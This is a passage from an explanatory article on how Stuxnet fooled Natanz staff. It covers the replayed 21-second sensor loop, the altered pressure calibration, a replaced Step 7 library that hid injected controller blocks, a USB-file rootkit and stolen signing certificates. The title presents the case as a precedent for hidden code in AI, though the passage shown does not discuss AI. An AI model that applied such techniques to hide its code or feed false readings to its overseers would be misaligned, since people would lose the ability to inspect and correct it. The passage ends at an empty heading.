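# How Stuxnet hid from the people running Natanz, and its use as a precedent for hidden code in AI development

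## The plant at Natanz and the malware built to damage it

Stuxnet is malicious software (malware) designed to break uranium centrifuges at Natanz, an enrichment plant in central Iran. A Belarusian security company found it in June 2010, when it had probably been inside the plant for more than two years. *Fully Operational*, the journalist Kim Zetter's written testimony for a US House hearing (2025), described it as the first known malicious code meant to damage the equipment that computers control. While it tampered with the centrifuges, the people in the control room saw normal readings. Engineers who inspected the control programs also found nothing wrong. Writers on AI development have since cited the case as a precedent for hidden code in AI systems. Whether it is a good precedent depends largely on what the staff at Natanz could see and how.

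### Centrifuges that kept breaking

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a weapon. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at supersonic speed in a tall, thin rotor. Molecules containing uranium-238 crowd towards the rotor wall, while those containing uranium-235 stay a little closer to the axis. Separate pipes then draw off the slightly enriched and slightly depleted gas.

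A single centrifuge enriches gas only slightly, so plants link many of them into a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-system security specialist Ralph Langner (2013) writes that each cascade at Natanz in the years of the attack had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with fresh gas entering at stage 10.

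These cascades used the IR-1, a European centrifuge design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen and passed on. Its rotor normally turns 63,000 times a minute and breaks easily. The gas inside is at near-vacuum pressure. A moderate rise in pressure pushes more gas into the rotor and strains its wall, and at about 100 millibars, at room temperature, the gas turns solid. Spinning the rotor too fast also strains the wall. The rotor shakes at several critical speeds below its working speed, so every start and stop carries some risk of a crack.

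Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably. Langner estimates from international inspectors' reports that the machines did at best half the work they could do in theory, probably because Iran had lowered the gas pressure to protect the rotors. Iran could tolerate constant breakage because it mass-produced centrifuges faster than they broke. In the summer of 2010 it had about 5,000 in stock and about 4,000 in operation.

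Iran needed a way to keep a cascade running while some of its centrifuges failed. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves. When a machine began to shake, the valves cut it off from the shared pipes, and technicians could replace it while its neighbours kept spinning. But closing off several machines in one stage raised the pressure in the remaining ones. So Iran gave every stage an exhaust valve, which opened when the pressure passed a set limit and let gas escape into a dump system. Urenco, the European company whose design the IR-1 descends from, had run its original cascade without any valves of this kind. Natanz could not have sustained enrichment without this whole arrangement, called the Cascade Protection System.

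Centrifuge failures therefore became routine. The control room screens showed each working centrifuge as a green dot and each isolated one as a grey dot, and press photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 show two grey dots left visible on a screen. Staff would have had no particular reason to suspect sabotage when a few more rotors cracked.

### From a sensor to the control room

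Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) operated the valves and motors at Natanz. A controller is a small industrial computer that runs one program in an endless loop. It reads the sensors, works out what to do, and sets the valves or motors accordingly. Langner pieced together how these devices were connected from the attack code and Iranian television footage, including the screens visible in it. He never spotted the Siemens controllers themselves, whose details Iran kept even from inspectors, so he inferred a few of the connections described below.

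In each stage of a cascade, a sensor on the pipe turns the gas pressure into an electrical signal. A small device dedicated to that stage converts the signal into a number, compares it with the limit and works the exhaust valve. The device is also linked, most likely through a converter and a local network for plant equipment, to a larger Siemens controller that oversees the protection system. This controller holds the latest sensor values in its memory, where its program can use them. The display software in the control room, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects the value from the controller and shows it in millibars on a diagram of the cascade. A second box beside it probably shows the difference between the actual and intended pressure, where someone watching would notice a dangerous trend.

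Operators in the control room have no independent readings from the pipe. Their screens show whatever values the controller supplies, and any alarm built into the display software relies on those same values. One of Stuxnet's payloads exploited this by showing recorded normal values instead of the true ones.

### From the engineer's computer to the controller

A second path carries programs in the other direction, to the controllers. Controllers have no keyboard or screen, so an engineer writes the program on an engineering workstation, an ordinary Windows computer with the vendor's software on it. For the Siemens controllers at Natanz, that software was Step 7. The workstation is often a laptop, because many controllers have no network connection and the engineer has to walk to the cabinet and plug in a cable. The program consists of blocks of instructions and blocks of data. Once the engineer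 has loaded them, the controller runs the program on its own and the laptop can be disconnected.

Engineers use the same equipment to check a program. To see what a controller is running, they use Step 7 to fetch and display its code blocks, so they see only what the workstation's software shows them. Stuxnet altered that software to hide its own code.

Operators and engineers therefore relied on different sources of information, and the malware's makers had to deal with both groups. An operator sits in the control room, watches the process and intervenes by mouse click. Operators usually work the valves this way during the start-up of a cascade. They see pressures, valve positions and dots on their screens, and do not normally look at program code. An engineer writes, loads and checks the programs, and is the person to call when the process goes wrong for no visible reason. Accounts of Stuxnet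 often blur the two roles. Zetter's testimony, for example, places "engineers" at both the monitoring stations and the programming computers. The technicians who replaced broken centrifuges saw the wreckage, but cracked rotors were familiar at Natanz and did not by themselves point to the controllers.

Stuxnet entered Natanz through the same route engineers used to program its control systems. The plant had no direct connection to the internet, but the control systems still needed programming, and people, including some outside contractors, carried the computers and USB sticks for that job in and out.

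### Two payloads

The part of a piece of malware that does the damage is its payload, as distinct from the part that spreads it. Stuxnet had two:

- The overpressure attack targeted Siemens S7-417 controllers, which ran the Cascade Protection System, and closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges.
- The rotor-speed attack targeted the smaller Siemens S7-315 controllers, which ran the centrifuges' drives, and made the rotors spin too fast and later slowed them almost to a stop.

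A single S7-417 controlled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, while each S7-315 controlled the 164 drives of one cascade. One payload exploited the centrifuges' vulnerability to pressure and the other their vulnerability to speed, both of which Iran already knew from experience. The broken rotors would have looked much like the ones it was already replacing.

The code shows that Natanz was the target. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that, before starting the overpressure attack, the malware checked the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors. It looked for cascade modules (groups of cascades) numbered A21 to A28, which include the publicly known modules A24, A26 and A28 at Natanz. It also carried a list of how many centrifuges to expect in each of 15 stages, from 2 at one end, through 24 at stage 10, to 4 at the other, for a total of 164.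 A plant of another kind is very unlikely to match this by chance, and the payload stayed inactive on computers elsewhere.

### The versions, 2005 to 2010

Most of the dates below come from McDonald and colleagues, whose employer had already published a detailed analysis of the later versions. The version numbers come from the malware itself.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | Someone registers the internet servers that version 0.5 later contacts |
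| 15 November 2007 | Someone submits a sample of version 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service |
| 22 June 2009 | Build date of version 1.001 |
| 4 July 2009 | Date on which version 0.5 stops infecting new computers |
| 1 March 2010 | Build date of version 1.100 |
| 14 April 2010 | Build date of version 1.101 |
| 17 June 2010 | The Belarusian company VirusBlokAda identifies the malware |

The starting date of "about 2005" is based on the server registration, which shows that somebody was preparing an operation but not that working code existed. The timestamps inside version 0.5 do not help, since most of them give dates around 2001 that Symantec considered unreliable. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a 2026 article in Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, reports that the developers ran a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006 and updated the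 code that May, and that a Dutch mole installed it on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007.

The scanning service was VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file and have many antivirus programs examine it. The uploader of this file is unknown. None of the antivirus companies understood what it was, and about six years passed before researchers recognised it, using the later versions as a guide. Langner recalls that in 2010 his team assumed the simple rotor-speed attack had come before the far more elaborate overpressure attack, because engineering usually goes from simple to complex. The 2007 sample showed that the overpressure attack had come first. The later versions still contained the code for that attack, switched off.

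The versions also spread differently. Version 0.5 spread only inside Step 7 project files, which engineers exchange when they program controllers. From 2009 the malware could also copy itself across local networks and by USB stick to computers with no Siemens software. Langner reads the change as a sign that the attackers had lost their direct route to the plant's workstations, or that other firms had installed the drive system. The infection records are consistent with the malware reaching Natanz through other companies. In *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World’s First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from her book *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), Zetter used the malware's logs of its own spread to trace version 1.001 to an Iranian company called Foolad Technic on 23 June 2009, the day after the build. By 7 July it had reached three more Iranian industrial control companies, any of which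 might have had staff going into Natanz.

The date the first version reached Natanz is less certain. Zetter's book excerpt puts its release about a year before June 2009, but her 2025 testimony gives late 2007 as the accepted date of the first infection there. The 2007 date fits the VirusTotal sample better, since a copy was already in circulation by November of that year. Symantec also knew of other versions that nobody has recovered, so the table is probably incomplete.

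### Who made it

Most accounts hold the United States and Israel jointly responsible for Stuxnet. That attribution rests on what officials told reporters, as the technical analyses reached no conclusion about who wrote the code. The evidence about the target can be checked directly, since anyone with the skill can examine the code and find the figure of 164 centrifuges in it.

The main source is David Sanger's New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), based on 18 months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials and outside experts, none of whom allowed him to use their names. By their account, the operation, code-named Olympic Games, took shape under President George W. Bush from 2006 and accelerated under President Barack Obama. The US National Security Agency and a secret Israeli unit wrote the malware together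 and tested it on centrifuges of the same stolen design, some of which the United States had acquired when Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003.

The claim that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet came from anonymous officials, several of them plainly proud of the operation, which is a reason for caution, but it has held up well. Within days, the Washington Post reporters Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick named the same two countries in a story that Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) excerpted. Zetter, who has followed the case for longer than almost anyone, also attributes Stuxnet to them. Langner offers some support from engineering. He argues that code this intricate could not have worked without trials on a full mock-up cascade containing real uranium hexafluoride, a facility beyond the reach of criminals or terrorists. This limits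 the suspects to states but does not identify which ones.

The details are less certain. Sanger's sources describe officials laying the rubble of a test centrifuge on a table in the White House Situation Room towards the end of Bush's term, then declaring the malware ready for use. In Zetter's chronology, Bush saw the results of a successful test in 2006. The sample from November 2007 is also hard to reconcile with a first deployment at the end of his presidency. Langner considers Sanger's account of how the malware got out of Natanz technically impossible.

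As of 2026, neither government had formally acknowledged making or using Stuxnet. Computerwoche reported that a White House spokesman declined to comment on Sanger's article when it appeared. The closest to an admission came a year earlier, when the American broadcaster PBS cited a remark by Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for arms control, that the United States was glad Iran was having trouble with its centrifuges and that the United States was doing what it could to complicate matters. In July 2025 CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, still cited "independent reports" for the attribution. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the malware that month. The official record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), opens with a statement by Chairman Andrew Garbarino that describes the weapon, its target and a reported toll of a thousand centrifuges,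 but does not mention who built it.

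## False readings: what the control room was shown

A false reading, in the case of Stuxnet, is a normal-looking value that replaces the true one while the plant is doing something else. Operators have little reason to question it. A missing reading is less likely to mislead them, since a blank field or an error message at least shows that the measurement has failed. A frozen reading was true when the system last updated it but is now out of date. Operators may notice this if the quantity usually fluctuates, as gas pressure does, but are unlikely to if it normally stays constant. People can also misunderstand a true reading. Staff at Natanz could have seen a grey dot for a rotor that malware had cracked and blamed ordinary wear.

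During its overpressure attack, Stuxnet used a recording to show false readings. During the rotor-speed attack, the screens showed outdated speeds, but the main analyses differ on whether these values were recorded or frozen.

### The 21-second loop

The overpressure attack ran on the S7-417 controllers of the Cascade Protection System. Normally the controller's operating system passes sensor signals to the engineers' program and carries the program's commands to the valves. Langner found that the malware disabled this function and relayed the signals and commands itself, so the engineers' program was connected to the pipes and valves only through the malware. Computer security specialists call this a man-in-the-middle attack. Between attacks, the malware passed everything on unaltered, and the plant ran as usual.

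The malware could stay in that position for a month or so before doing anything else. According to McDonald and colleagues, it first waited for the enrichment process to settle. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for a combined total of more than 297 days. Most of the pressures had to be within an expected range. The code also checked the auxiliary valves, which serve a stage or a whole cascade rather than a single centrifuge. It required that none of them had moved during 300 successive checks, and that between three and seven of the first 21 had opened at some point in the previous two days. These conditions presumably helped the recording as well as the attack, since a recording made during a start-up or a fault would have looked odd when the malware played it back.

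Once the plant met the conditions, the malware took 21 snapshots of the signals reaching the controller, one second apart. It then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. Langner described this prerecorded input in November 2010, and Langner (2011) noted that Symantec confirmed it in an update three months later.

The recording lasted 21 seconds, not the 21 days that some accounts of Stuxnet give. Langner reports 21 seconds, as do McDonald and colleagues and version 1.4 of the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, which Symantec based on the later, disabled copy of the payload. The dossier describes seven blocks of memory with three compartments each, enough for 21 snapshots at one per compartment. Recording 21 days at the same rate would have required about 1.8 million snapshots. The confusion may have started with the dossier's appendix, which gives 21 days as how long the malware keeps infecting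 USB sticks.

With the loop running, the malware closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of six cascades. It shut both ends of each cascade but left the feed stage, where fresh gas enters, fully open, so gas kept flowing in and the pressure rose. The malware still received the true pressures, and it waited until the pressure near the feed stage reached five times its expected value or about two hours had passed. In two hours, the 21-second loop would have repeated more than 340 times. The malware then opened most of the auxiliary valves, waited about three minutes, blocked all changes for another seven minutes and started again. The 2011 dossier had put the attack phase at seven minutes, but Symantec's analysts were then working from an unfinished copy of the code.

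Analysts disagree about what the auxiliary valves were. McDonald and colleagues thought they controlled the flow into and out of the stages. In a reply to their report, Langner identified the first fifteen as the stages' exhaust valves, citing a picture of a control room screen on which they lead to a separate collecting pipe. If he is right, opening them at the end would have let the trapped gas escape before the true pressures returned to the screens.

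The malware needed some values that the recording did not supply. Partway through the attack, it opened valves at one end of a single cascade to measure a real low pressure, which it stored for later replay. If it had failed to capture the normal pressure beforehand, it skipped this step and used default values written into the code, so some of the numbers sent to the control room would not have been measurements.

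Commands to the valves failed too. The engineers' program kept sending them, but they had no effect. McDonald and colleagues add that the malware would have blocked an operator who tried to change a valve during an attack. The looped signals would presumably have kept showing the valve in its old position, so a click that changed nothing was one of the few clues an operator could have got from the screen.

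In his TED talk *Cracking Stuxnet, a 21st-century cyber weapon*, Langner (2011) compared the replay to heist films in which thieves feed old footage to a security camera. The comparison is incomplete in an important way, because only a guard sees the footage in the films, while at Natanz the looped values also went to the engineers' program and to any alarms built into the display software.

### Why automatic protection mattered more

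Deceiving the operators would have achieved little by itself. The attackers also had to keep each stage's exhaust valve shut, because the valve had its own pressure controller, which would have opened it whether or not anyone was watching. In his 2020 video *The Stuxnet Story*, Langner points out that closing both ends of a cascade would have done nothing if these valves had still worked.

Langner suggests, with some uncertainty, that the malware altered the calibration of the pressure controllers. The calibration determines which pressure each electrical signal from a sensor represents. If malware overwrites it so that every signal is converted to a normal pressure, the controller never registers a pressure above the limit and never opens the valve, even if the sensor works correctly. The malware also had to alter the calibration for the sensors on the main feed pipe and on the pipes that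 draw off the enriched and depleted gas. Otherwise, the high pressure in the feed pipe and the low pressure in the other two would have automatically shut off the feed and set off an alarm.

This change also falsified readings outside the control room. The pressure controllers stood among the centrifuges and had small displays that staff could read as they walked through the hall. Langner thinks the attackers had more to fear from the staff in the hall than from the operators at their screens. But anyone who distrusted the screens and checked the pressure in the hall would also have seen a normal value.

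Langner and Symantec differ somewhat on the purpose of the recording. McDonald and colleagues at Symantec write that it kept both systems and technicians from noticing the attack. Langner also said in 2011 that it was meant to fool more than the operators. By 2020 he argued that it was meant mainly to deceive the engineers' program, which was still running, and that it was not even necessary for fooling people.

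His own analysis makes this hard to accept in full. The malware had already cut the program off from the valves, so the program could not have relieved the pressure even with true readings. But it could have passed the rising pressures on to the control room, where an alarm or an operator might have picked them up. The recording therefore still did much to hide the rising pressure from people at the plant. The exhaust valves stayed shut because of the altered calibration, if Langner is right about it.

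Another reason to target automatic protection is that human operators react too slowly to replace it. In his TED talk, Langner gives the example of a power station turbine that spins too fast and needs its relief valves opened within a millisecond. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) describes a similar problem at Natanz. When a centrifuge crashes, its rotational energy turns mainly into heat, and it releases a pulse of hot gas that can travel down the cascade and destroy other centrifuges. The vibration sensor therefore has to trigger the failing centrifuge's isolation within milliseconds. According to Langner's talk, the malware intercepted signals from both vibration and pressure sensors. During an attack, the control program could therefore have missed the warning from a failing centrifuge, and no operator could have acted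 in time.

Pressure built up more slowly. This could take up to about two hours, so an operator with true readings might have had time to stop it. But operators watching many cascades rely on alarms to know where to look, and the alarms in the display software used the looped values.

### The rotor-speed attack

The later, simpler payload ran on the S7-315 controllers and changed the speed of the centrifuge motors through frequency converters, which are programmable power supplies that set a motor's speed by the frequency of the current they deliver. One hertz is one turn of the rotor per second, so the centrifuge's nominal frequency of 1,064 Hz is about 63,800 turns a minute. Iran often ran its centrifuges more slowly. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites an official close to the international inspectors who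 put the usual figure at 1,007 Hz.

According to Symantec's dossier, at plants that mainly used converters from the Finnish company Vacon, Stuxnet began its cycle by checking that the drives were running between 807 and 1,210 Hz.

| Phase | Frequency ordered | Turns per minute | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | None | Unchanged | About 12.8 days the first time, then about 26.6 days |
| Further wait | None | Unchanged | 2 hours |
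| Speeding up | 1,410 Hz | 84,600 | 15 minutes |
| Observation and further wait | None | Unchanged | About 26.6 days and 2 hours |
| Slowing down and restarting | 2 Hz, then 1,064 Hz | 120, then about 63,800 | 50 minutes |

The malware ordered these speeds, but the rotors may not have reached them. Albright and colleagues calculated that converters accelerating at the rate set in the code would have reached only about 1,324 Hz after 15 minutes if they started at 1,007 Hz, or about 1,381 Hz if they started at 1,064 Hz. They thought the slowdown might have brought the speed less than 200 Hz below normal before the attack ended. The speeds reached during the acceleration could still have broken a rotor.

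During the 15 or 50 minutes of interference, the malware suspended the engineers' program, which the overpressure attack had left running on recorded input. Symantec's analysts think this kept the program from getting in the way of the malware's own commands. The malware also blocked a second routine on the controller that they assume handled emergency shutdowns. If they are right, operators who noticed a problem could not have shut the drives down safely. Albright and colleagues add that each attack switched off the converters' own warning and safety functions.

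The two main analyses disagree about what a screen would have shown in the meantime. Symantec's dossier says that Stuxnet recorded the earlier frequencies and, during the attack, played them back to WinCC, Siemens' software for control room displays. Langner calls the idea of a replay in this attack the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. He says the display software reads the speeds from the controller's memory, which only the engineers' program updates. With that program suspended, the memory kept the last values from before the attack.

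In both Langner's account and Symantec's, an operator would have seen much the same display, showing the normal speed from before the attack. Langner denies that the malware replayed sensor signals inside the controller, and he says the smaller S7-315 could not have supported that method anyway. His technical objection does not rule out Symantec's account, which places the playback on the Windows computer, in the altered Siemens software that handled data from the controller. It is still unclear whether the attackers built a separate deception for the display or needed none.

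Stale values could be enough here because staff set the rotor speed once and the converters hold it there, so a healthy drive shows an unchanging number. A constant pressure reading would have been more noticeable, which may be one reason the overpressure attack used a recording of changing values.

The staff at Natanz may not have watched the centrifuge speeds. Langner found no WinCC screen in the photographs and films of the control rooms, although there might have been operator panels elsewhere, such as in the cascade hall.

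### How seldom an attack was under way

The dossier's timings show how small a target an attack was for anyone who made occasional checks. The 26.6 days come from a counter in the malware, which registered up to 60 reports of normal speed a minute and had to reach 2,299,104. That takes at least 38,318 minutes. With the two-hour wait and the longer, 50-minute attack, the full cycle lasts 38,488 minutes, and the attack occupies

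50 ÷ 38,488 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent of the time.

For the 15-minute attack, the share is about 0.04 per cent. If reports of normal speed came in more slowly than the counter allowed, both shares would be smaller. For the overpressure attack, which waited about 30 days and interfered for at most a little over two hours, the share is roughly 0.3 per cent.

An operator who looked at a random moment in a cycle with the longer attack therefore had about a 1 in 770 chance of looking during the attack. With the shorter attack, the chance was about 1 in 2,560. Because the two attacks alternated, an operator would have needed about 820 random looks to have an even chance of looking during an attack at least once.

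Checks at fixed intervals do better. An hourly check would have fallen during five out of six of the 50-minute attacks and one in four of the 15-minute ones. But this would have helped only someone looking at or listening to the machines themselves, because the speed on a screen would still have appeared normal.

More than 99.8 per cent of the time, the malware was not interfering with the speeds, and the screens showed them correctly. A technician who compared the display with a separate instrument would almost always have found that the two agreed, and would have trusted the display more as a result. An engineer who checked the screens because a rotor had broken would probably have arrived after normal operation had resumed, when the readings were true but of little help in finding the cause.

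### What the malware could not falsify

The pitch of the sound a centrifuge makes depends on its speed. In 2013 Langner wrote that experienced staff should have been able to hear the rotor-speed attack if they had taken off their ear protection in the cascade hall. He goes further in the 2020 video, where he plays a recording of centrifuges at Natanz running normally, followed by the sound they would make at 84,000 turns a minute, and says that nobody could have missed the change. He adds that the cascades would have fallen silent at 2 Hz, which is below the range of human hearing.

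The estimates by Albright and colleagues suggest a less dramatic change. If the rotors lost less than 200 Hz before they sped up again, their pitch dropped by less than four semitones and they never fell silent. The speeding-up attack would have raised the pitch by between four and five semitones over a quarter of an hour. A listener could still notice a change of that size, particularly as the malware started the attack almost simultaneously on all the S7-315 controllers on the same network. But it would have been easier to miss than Langner's comparison of the two sounds suggests, especially for people wearing ear protection. Langner argues from acoustics and quotes nobody who was in the hall at the time.

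Stuxnet could not hide broken rotors either. During the rotor-speed attack, even the screens would have shown the breakage correctly, because the malware did not interfere with the Cascade Protection System. Symantec told Albright and colleagues that it had found no code that would stop the plant from emptying its centrifuges of gas in an emergency.

The attackers relied on the breakage looking ordinary. Officials close to the inspectors told Albright and colleagues that up to ten per cent of the centrifuges could fail in a year even in normal operation. At that rate, a cascade of 164 would lose about 16 a year, or roughly one every three weeks. Langner believes the overpressure attack was meant to strain the rotors so that they would wear out early, but not necessarily while the attack was running. A rotor that failed weeks later would have failed under normal pressure, with true readings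 on the screen.

This need to look ordinary limited how much damage the attackers could do at once. If they had let the pressure rise until the gas turned solid, they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller in a single run. Langner argues that they held back because Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily by examining the wreckage.

Finally, gas that went into the exhaust system did not come out as enriched uranium, and neither a loop of recorded values nor an altered calibration could change the amounts in the tanks. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that a plant like Natanz should need about ten units of feed for each unit of product. Natanz used more than that for most of 2007 and again from late 2008 into 2009, and several tonnes of enriched uranium ended up in the dump tanks. The institute thinks the overpressure attack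 may account for some of this, but not all, since the plant also had plenty of operating problems of its own.

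## Hidden code: what the engineers' tools left out

An engineer at Natanz who distrusted the control room screens could have looked at the controllers' programs in Step 7, the Siemens programming software. But on an infected workstation, Step 7 did not show anything Stuxnet had added.

### What counts as hidden

Hidden code is code that does not show up when the people responsible for a system inspect its software in their usual way. At Natanz, they used Step 7 to inspect it.

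Code can escape notice in other ways. Much of the code in any large program goes unread for years, though anyone who opens the file can see it. Someone can also plant a flaw in plain view, for example by setting a pressure limit in a control program ten times too high. An engineer who read the program would see the number but might take it for a typing error or assume a colleague had a reason for it.

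Some code is visible but hard to understand. In his conference slides *Stuxnet*, O Murchu (2010) reported that the malware carried at least 70 blocks of controller code in the compact form that controllers run. His team at Symantec converted all of it, with difficulty, back into the language engineers write in, and could then read every instruction. They still did not know what the code would do in a real plant, because that depended on which valves, motors and sensors the controller was connected to.

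These problems have different remedies. Somebody can read the unread code, an expert can work through the difficult code, and a suspicious reviewer may question the pressure limit. None of them can find hidden code until they change the tool they use to read code.

### The replaced library

Step 7 communicates with a controller through a library, a file of functions that other programs can call. The functions let an engineer do things such as read a block of code from the controller or load a new one. Symantec found that Stuxnet renamed Siemens' library and installed its own file under the original name. *Primary Stuxnet Advisory*, from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, reported the same two files on a test machine that the team had deliberately infected.

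The replacement library offered all 109 functions of the original, so Step 7 ran normally. It passed calls to 93 of them on to the renamed original and intercepted calls to the other 16, including the functions for reading, listing, writing and deleting blocks. A different program on the same workstation would also have missed the hidden code if it used the same library.

The replacement library also planted the code it later hid. For the rotor-speed attack, it looked for suitable S7-315 controllers every 15 minutes and wrote about 20 blocks to each. It inserted instructions at the start of the engineers' main block, which the controller runs on every pass through its program, and their watchdog block, which runs every tenth of a second to catch urgent problems. It also replaced a standard block that receives messages from the frequency converters. The other blocks it wrote were new.

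### Reading, listing and writing

An engineer checking a controller would typically start by reading a block. Symantec explained in a September 2010 post that when the engineer asked for the main block or the watchdog block, the library fetched the infected block, removed the added instructions and returned the engineers' own code. For the standard block that receives messages, the malware had kept the original under another number and returned that. An engineer who compared these blocks with the copies saved on the workstation should have found no difference.

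Requests for one of the new, entirely malicious blocks produced an error. This was a possible clue, but an engineer would have seen it only by requesting the block by number, and had no way of knowing the number.

The obvious way to look for hidden code is to list all the blocks on the controller. When engineers did this, Stuxnet's library checked a value in each block's header and left out the malicious ones, so the engineers saw only the blocks they expected.

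An engineer who suspected a fault might have reloaded the program from a good copy. The library would then have added the malicious instructions to the new main and watchdog blocks before sending them to the controller, reinfecting it. If the engineer had read the blocks back to check, the library would have removed the instructions from what it returned, so the display would have matched the good copy.

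The deception was imperfect in places. If an engineer wrote a new version of the standard message block, the malware stored it where it kept the original and left its own version running. A second attempt to write the block produced an error. Symantec notes that engineers usually write such blocks only once, so few would have seen the error. The malware also monitored requests to delete blocks, and in at least one case could replace the block an engineer had deleted with an empty one.

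Ordinary maintenance also helped the malware track changes at the plant for the overpressure attack. McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5 replaced a second Step 7 library and used the replacement to examine how the engineers had labelled and connected their equipment. The malware repeated this check each time an engineer loaded a program onto a controller, to make sure the plant still matched its target.

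### What an uninfected workstation would have shown

A rootkit is software that hides other software by altering what a system reports about itself. Symantec called Stuxnet's the first rootkit for controllers, which is slightly misleading because the code that did the hiding was all in the replaced library on the Windows workstation, not on the controller. The controller stored the malicious blocks much like any others, and an engineer who connected an uninfected workstation could have read them.

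Symantec's early descriptions already implied this. One, quoted by Krebs on Security (2010), said that "a programmer using an infected machine" would not see the added code. Symantec's *Detecting PLC Infections*, a post from October 2010, instructed staff to remove the malware from the Windows computer first, then open the controller's program in a clean environment and look at the main block and the watchdog block. On an S7-315 with the rotor-speed payload, both would start with a few instructions that the engineers had not written. Anyone who examined the controller before cleaning the computer would still have been looking through the replaced library.

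The October post treats the overpressure payload only as a worst case, because the versions known at the time contained a disabled copy. Symantec wrote that if that code got onto an S7-417 and ran, the main block would start with a recognisable call to it. In February 2011, Langner found it implausible that the attackers had disabled the code, and suggested that a block Symantec considered missing might belong to the plant's own program. By 2013, he too wrote that the later versions no longer ran the overpressure attack.

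McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5, which contained the working version of the overpressure attack, had replaced the communication library by the same technique. It intercepted nine functions instead of 16, but these included the ones for reading, listing, writing and deleting blocks. (Five of the seven functions added later handle individual values rather than blocks, which fits Symantec's view that the later malware replayed old speeds to the display through the workstation.) The payload also intercepted sensor signals and valve commands on the controller, but this did not affect how the program was shown to engineers. An uninfected workstation should therefore have revealed both payloads. Symantec described exactly what an engineer would find for the rotor-speed attack, but for the overpressure attack this conclusion is based on the design of the code.

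Langner makes the check sound easy. He points out that a controller could not infect a laptop, because it held only the payload, not the code that spread the malware. Checking a workstation for infection took no special software either, since Stuxnet did not hide the renamed library and a search in Windows Explorer would have found it.

Before the summer of 2010, though, nobody at Natanz had a reason to search for that file name. Keeping a workstation clean was also harder than Langner's account suggests. Opening an infected Step 7 project was enough to infect the computer, and engineers would have needed the plant's project files to compare the controller's program with the one they had written. An engineer who copied those files onto a new laptop could have infected it before connecting it to anything. A 64-bit version of Windows would have given some accidental protection, because the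 later malware shut itself down on 64-bit machines, but only if the Siemens software ran on it.

Even after Stuxnet was discovered, owners could not always tell whether a computer was clean. ICS-CERT's *Stuxnet Malware Mitigation (Update B)* warned in 2010 that the removal tool Siemens recommended could leave altered files and database tables behind, and that nobody yet knew whether these might cause trouble later. It advised owners to decide with Siemens whether to clean a computer or rebuild it completely.

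Engineers could also have noticed the code without reading the blocks. Langner's laboratory recorded the traffic between a controller and an infected computer running WinCC, the Siemens display software. Every five seconds, the computer requested data from a block outside the legitimate program. He thinks specialists who examined this traffic at Natanz would have realised within hours that something was wrong, if the plant used WinCC for its drives at all. He also expects that engineers would sooner or later have noticed their program stopping for up to an hour during the rotor-speed attack, for instance by adding their own debugging code. A simple counter in the program would have stopped too. But he says they would first have needed some hint that the rotor speeds were the problem.

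### Hidden files and disguised drivers

The 2010 versions of Stuxnet also contained a Windows rootkit. When someone opens a folder, Windows gets a list of its contents from the file system. Stuxnet installed a driver, a program with deep access to Windows, that intercepted this list and removed the two types of file the malware used to spread on USB sticks. Someone who plugged in an infected stick saw only their own files, and so did not suspect the stick before passing it on or connect it with an infection afterwards.

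This method resembles the one Stuxnet used for the list of blocks on a controller, and the files on the stick count as hidden for the same reason. The driver itself doesn't count as hidden, because it was an ordinary file in a Windows system folder. So was a second driver, which restarted the malware whenever the computer booted. The malware disguised both drivers by changing their dates to match those of other files in the folder, but anyone who looked could still see them. Version 0.5 also used a disguise. According to Langner, its infected project files looked almost like legitimate Step 7 projects, or at worst pirated ones, and the only oddity was a missing copyright notice and licence.

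Digital signatures made two Stuxnet drivers look like the work of Taiwanese hardware companies. Someone had signed the first in January 2010 as Realtek, a large maker of computer components. The certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, and the next day the security company ESET identified the second driver, signed as JMicron. VeriSign revoked that certificate on 22 July. *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010), a post on ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, reported that JMicron had used the same certificate to sign its own drivers, and concluded that someone had stolen it.

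How the thieves got the certificates is unknown. The two companies had offices in the same science park, so Symantec suspected that somebody had physically entered both. *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, on the security company Kaspersky's Securelist site, raises the possibility of an insider or of malware designed to steal certificates.

Stuxnet could have run without the signatures on its drivers. Chappell's *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader* explains that Stuxnet ran only on 32-bit Windows, which noted when a driver had no signature but did not require one. WeLiveSecurity's *Why steal digital certificates* (2010) therefore overstates the requirement when it says that Windows 7 refuses drivers without a valid signature. Chappell also found that the driver that restarted the malware carried a build date about a year earlier than its signature. Symantec's sample from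 June 2009 had no signed drivers.

The drivers' digital signatures made them less suspicious. Windows installed them without a warning, and anyone who checked the certificate found the name of a well-known manufacturer. Security programs were also less likely to flag them. Securelist wrote in July 2010 that these programs tend to treat signed files as safe and often add them to a list of approved software automatically.

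### What a valid signature proves

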